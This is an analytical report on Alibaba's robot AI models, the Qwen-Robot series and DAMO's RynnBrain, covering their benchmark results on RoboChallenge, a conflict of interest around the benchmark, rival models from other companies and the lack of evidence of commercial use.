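Alibaba's Qwen group was also working on robots. In October 2025, Justin Lin, then Qwen's technology lead, announced a "small team for robotics and embodied AI" within Qwen, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025). Qwen released three models on 16 June 2026.

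*Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* (Chen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that the Qwen-Robot series was the company's first suite of AI models for robots. Yicai's headline, *阿里发布首个具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* (2026), also calls the series Alibaba's first large embodied model. Both are wrong, because RynnBrain had come out four months earlier. The press release made the narrower claim that these were the first such models based on Qwen and made for robotics, but even that is doubtful, since RynnBrain is based on Qwen3-VL. The text of Yicai's article makes the most defensible claim, that this is the first complete embodied series in the Qwen family.

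The two lines differ mainly in what they output:

| Model | Team | Output |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain base models, CoP and Plan | DAMO | Text with coordinates |
| RynnBrain-Nav | DAMO | One of four movement commands |
| RynnBrain-VLA (weights not released) | DAMO | Arm movements |
| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen | Arm movements |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen | A robot's path through its surroundings |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | Qwen | Video of what would happen next |

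The Qwen team wrote in its announcement that "seeing is not acting," as quoted in eWeek's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen’s First Suite of AI Models for Robots*. Most of what DAMO released in February handles perception. Qwen-RobotWorld, which generates videos, has no counterpart in the RynnBrain family. Developers can use its videos as training material, or have a robot's software preview a movement before carrying it out.

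Qwen-RobotManip is the model most similar to RynnBrain-VLA. The Qwen team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a shared list of 80 numbers for different robots' movements, much like the 81-number list that DAMO used a month later. Its more distinctive idea is to describe each gripper movement as the camera sees it. If two differently designed arms move a cup towards the right of the picture, their joints turn by different amounts, but the numbers for the movement are similar, so recordings from one arm can help train the other. This method requires measuring exactly where the camera sits in relation to the arm.

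The training data totals about 38,100 hours, all from open sources. Roughly 24,800 of those hours are copies, made by software that replaced the human hands in 1,933 hours of video with 15 different pairs of robot arms. The distinct material is therefore closer to 13,400 hours, including some from simulators.

Alibaba's press release claimed a threefold improvement over the previous best model in transferring skills between robots, which would allow deployment on varied hardware "with minimal retraining". The figures come from a simulated test in which the model learned on one robot and then controlled three others. It succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for π0.5 using the same way of describing movements. However, π0.5 succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time when it controlled the joints directly, which makes the improvement 2.6-fold. Alibaba's model still failed about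 three times out of four, so it would need retraining for new robots. On the Franka arm, the type DAMO used in February, it succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time.

In the Qwen team's trials on real robots, the model completed 31 of 35 attempts at practised tasks after training on 22.9 hours of demonstrations from one two-armed robot. On a different two-armed robot, with 130 demonstrations across five tasks, it removed a bottle cap and put it down in 3 of 10 attempts and never inserted a screw.

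### Thirty tasks on real robots

Alibaba's best evidence from outside the company comes from RoboChallenge, a benchmark whose organisers run developers' policies on real robots. Its Table30 v1 test has 30 tabletop tasks on four kinds of robot. Qwen-RobotManip entered the generalist track, which allows one policy per kind of robot rather than one per task. The organisers supply demonstrations of all 30 tasks, so the policies have already been trained on them.

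Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and Dexmal's DM0 in 37 per cent. All the scores for single tasks are multiples of 10 per cent, which fits ten attempts per task. On that assumption the totals break down as follows:

| Robot | Attempts | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA (two arms) | 110 | 46 | 21 |
| ARX5 | 110 | 51 | 50 |
| UR5 | 60 | 31 | 35 |
| Franka | 20 | 7 | 5 |
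| **Total** | **300** | **135** | **111** |

The whole lead comes from the two-armed robot. On the other three robots, DM0 is ahead by one success, 90 to 89. The Qwen team attributes the lead to its training data, which is believable because more than four fifths of the hours show two-armed robots.

Qwen-RobotManip did better on 16 tasks and DM0 on seven, with seven ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time. Oddly, DM0 succeeded nine times at opening a drawer with the ARX5, while Qwen-RobotManip never did. Qwen-RobotManip still got 47 points out of 100 for partial progress, so it seems to have repeatedly made the same mistake late in the task.

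李 reported in *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* that two versions of the model, entered as Lira and Atlas, took the top two places. The article lists plugging in a network cable and pouring out fries with two arms among the difficult tasks the model completed. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts at each task.

李 also calls the benchmark third-party, which is only partly right. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) was written entirely by employees of Dexmal and Hugging Face. Dexmal helped set up the test and makes DM0, one of the competing models. Alibaba, whose Qwen team submitted the winning model, led an investment round in Dexmal in November 2025 (Pandaily, *Dexmal Secures ~¥1B (~$140M) Across Two Rounds*, 2025), and DealStreetAsia's *China Digest* also names it among the investors. Dexmal therefore had a stake in the success of both its own model and its shareholder's. Because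 these interests conflict and the Qwen team submitted its model under an anonymous name, there is no particular reason to distrust the scores. They are still better evidence than a trial that Alibaba's own staff ran and judged.

Qwen's 45 per cent success rate on RoboChallenge doesn't show that its line of models is better than DAMO's. RynnBrain's downloadable models can't enter RoboChallenge because they don't output arm movements. DAMO's July success rate of 86.7 per cent isn't comparable with Qwen's. π0.5 scored 65 per cent in DAMO's trials and 17.7 per cent on RoboChallenge, so the RoboChallenge tasks must have been much harder, or the conditions stricter.

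### How the two teams are related

The only relation Alibaba has stated is that DAMO trained RynnBrain from Qwen's models. The June press release does not mention RynnBrain.

It does, however, describe a system with a planner. When asked to check whether someone left a green umbrella in a café, a general-purpose Qwen model plans the search and calls on Qwen-RobotNav to move the robot. DAMO designed RynnBrain to do this kind of planning. Alibaba is well placed to test whether RynnBrain would do it better than the general model, but there is no sign that it has published a comparison.

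DAMO's July abstract comes closest to comparing the two teams' models. *RynnBrain 1.1* reports that policies that started from RynnBrain outperformed "Qwen-based" ones. But the Qwen-based policies were DAMO's own adaptations of a general Qwen model, not Qwen-RobotManip, which had come out a month before. By November DAMO was building RynnUnify on Nvidia's Cosmos 3 instead of a Qwen model, so the teams' work may be diverging.

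Alibaba's mapping service, Amap, runs a third line of robotics work. Cao (2026), in *Alibaba unit says 5-in-1 AI gives robots unified brain, body*, reported on 23 July that Amap had introduced a five-part robot framework called ABot. Amap said the industry lacked a complete system that could improve itself. In June, an ABot model had been among the rivals that Qwen-RobotManip beat in simulation. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, has a separate robotics company, Robbyant.

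Besides Dexmal, Alibaba has probably invested in X Square Robot, which makes its own foundation models. In a press release about its own funding, X Square Robot (2026) describes itself as the only company of its kind backed by all four of China's big internet groups.

Alibaba may be deliberately backing several approaches until one works, or separate divisions may each have wanted a robot model. The public statements fit both explanations. Either way, developers have no public commitment from Alibaba to RynnBrain as its main robot model.

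### Rival models in late 2026

Companies outside Alibaba also disagree about how to divide the work among models. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 combines reasoning, video prediction and movement in a single model. AI Beat (2026), a small blog, contrasts its 64-billion-parameter version with Qwen's three separate models. Nvidia also makes the GR00T policies. On Nvidia's leaderboard of policies in simulation, Cosmos3-Edge-Policy was 17th, with 112 successes in the first set of 420 attempts, and GR00T N1.6 was 19th, with 42. Rankings vary with the test. The newer GR00T N1.7 came second to DAMO's policy in July, ahead of π0.5, but was well behind π0.5 in the Qwen team's simulated tests.

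Tencent's Hy-Embodied is closer to RynnBrain in purpose. It was the strongest open rival in DeepCybo's comparison across 28 benchmarks. Tencent also has a platform for robot developers, Tairos, which is used with Dobot's arms on factory production lines, according to the AI-generated summary on Caixin's page. Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied, another open model that perceives and plans, trailed RynnBrain in DAMO's February tables.

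Google seems to have come closest to using robots for real work. Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on 10 November. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success. That rate is impressive but perhaps not yet high enough for a factory. If each part counts as an attempt and the robot handles two a minute, it would fail about five times an hour, and someone would have to deal with each failure. Although Google reported the figure itself, the result goes well beyond anything Alibaba has published about RynnBrain. DAMO's own staff ran all of RynnBrain's counted robot trials.

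General-purpose models may be the more serious competition. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had several models control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. A simulated robot is easier to control than a real one, and a model like Astra costs far more to run than one with 8 billion parameters. But the argument for a specialised robot brain, that general models can't connect what they know to a physical scene, is weaker than it was in February.

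*RoboColosseum* (2026), a benchmark from November, should allow a more direct comparison. It tests five VLAs and three general AI agents on the same four kinds of real robot at different sites. One track allows no training on the tasks, and the other allows a controlled amount. RynnBrain's base models would again need a policy to take part as a VLA, though they could presumably compete as agents if the organisers gave them the same tools.

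### Commercial use

None of the company statements or news reports about RynnBrain names a customer or a commercial robot that uses it. There may still be some, because the licence lets a company use RynnBrain in a product without telling anyone. But Alibaba would have had good reason to mention a customer when it released RynnBrain 1.1 in July, and DAMO's report describes only laboratory trials.

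There is slightly more evidence of business use for Alibaba's other robotics lines. Chen repeats Alibaba's statement that selected Alibaba Cloud clients were already testing the Qwen robot models in June. Alibaba did not name the clients or say what the robots did, and a pilot can end without a purchase. In December, *What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026) described Robbyant's attempts to use one brain for different robots, in places from factories to pharmacies. Robbyant belongs to Ant, so this is not evidence that a business has adopted RynnBrain.
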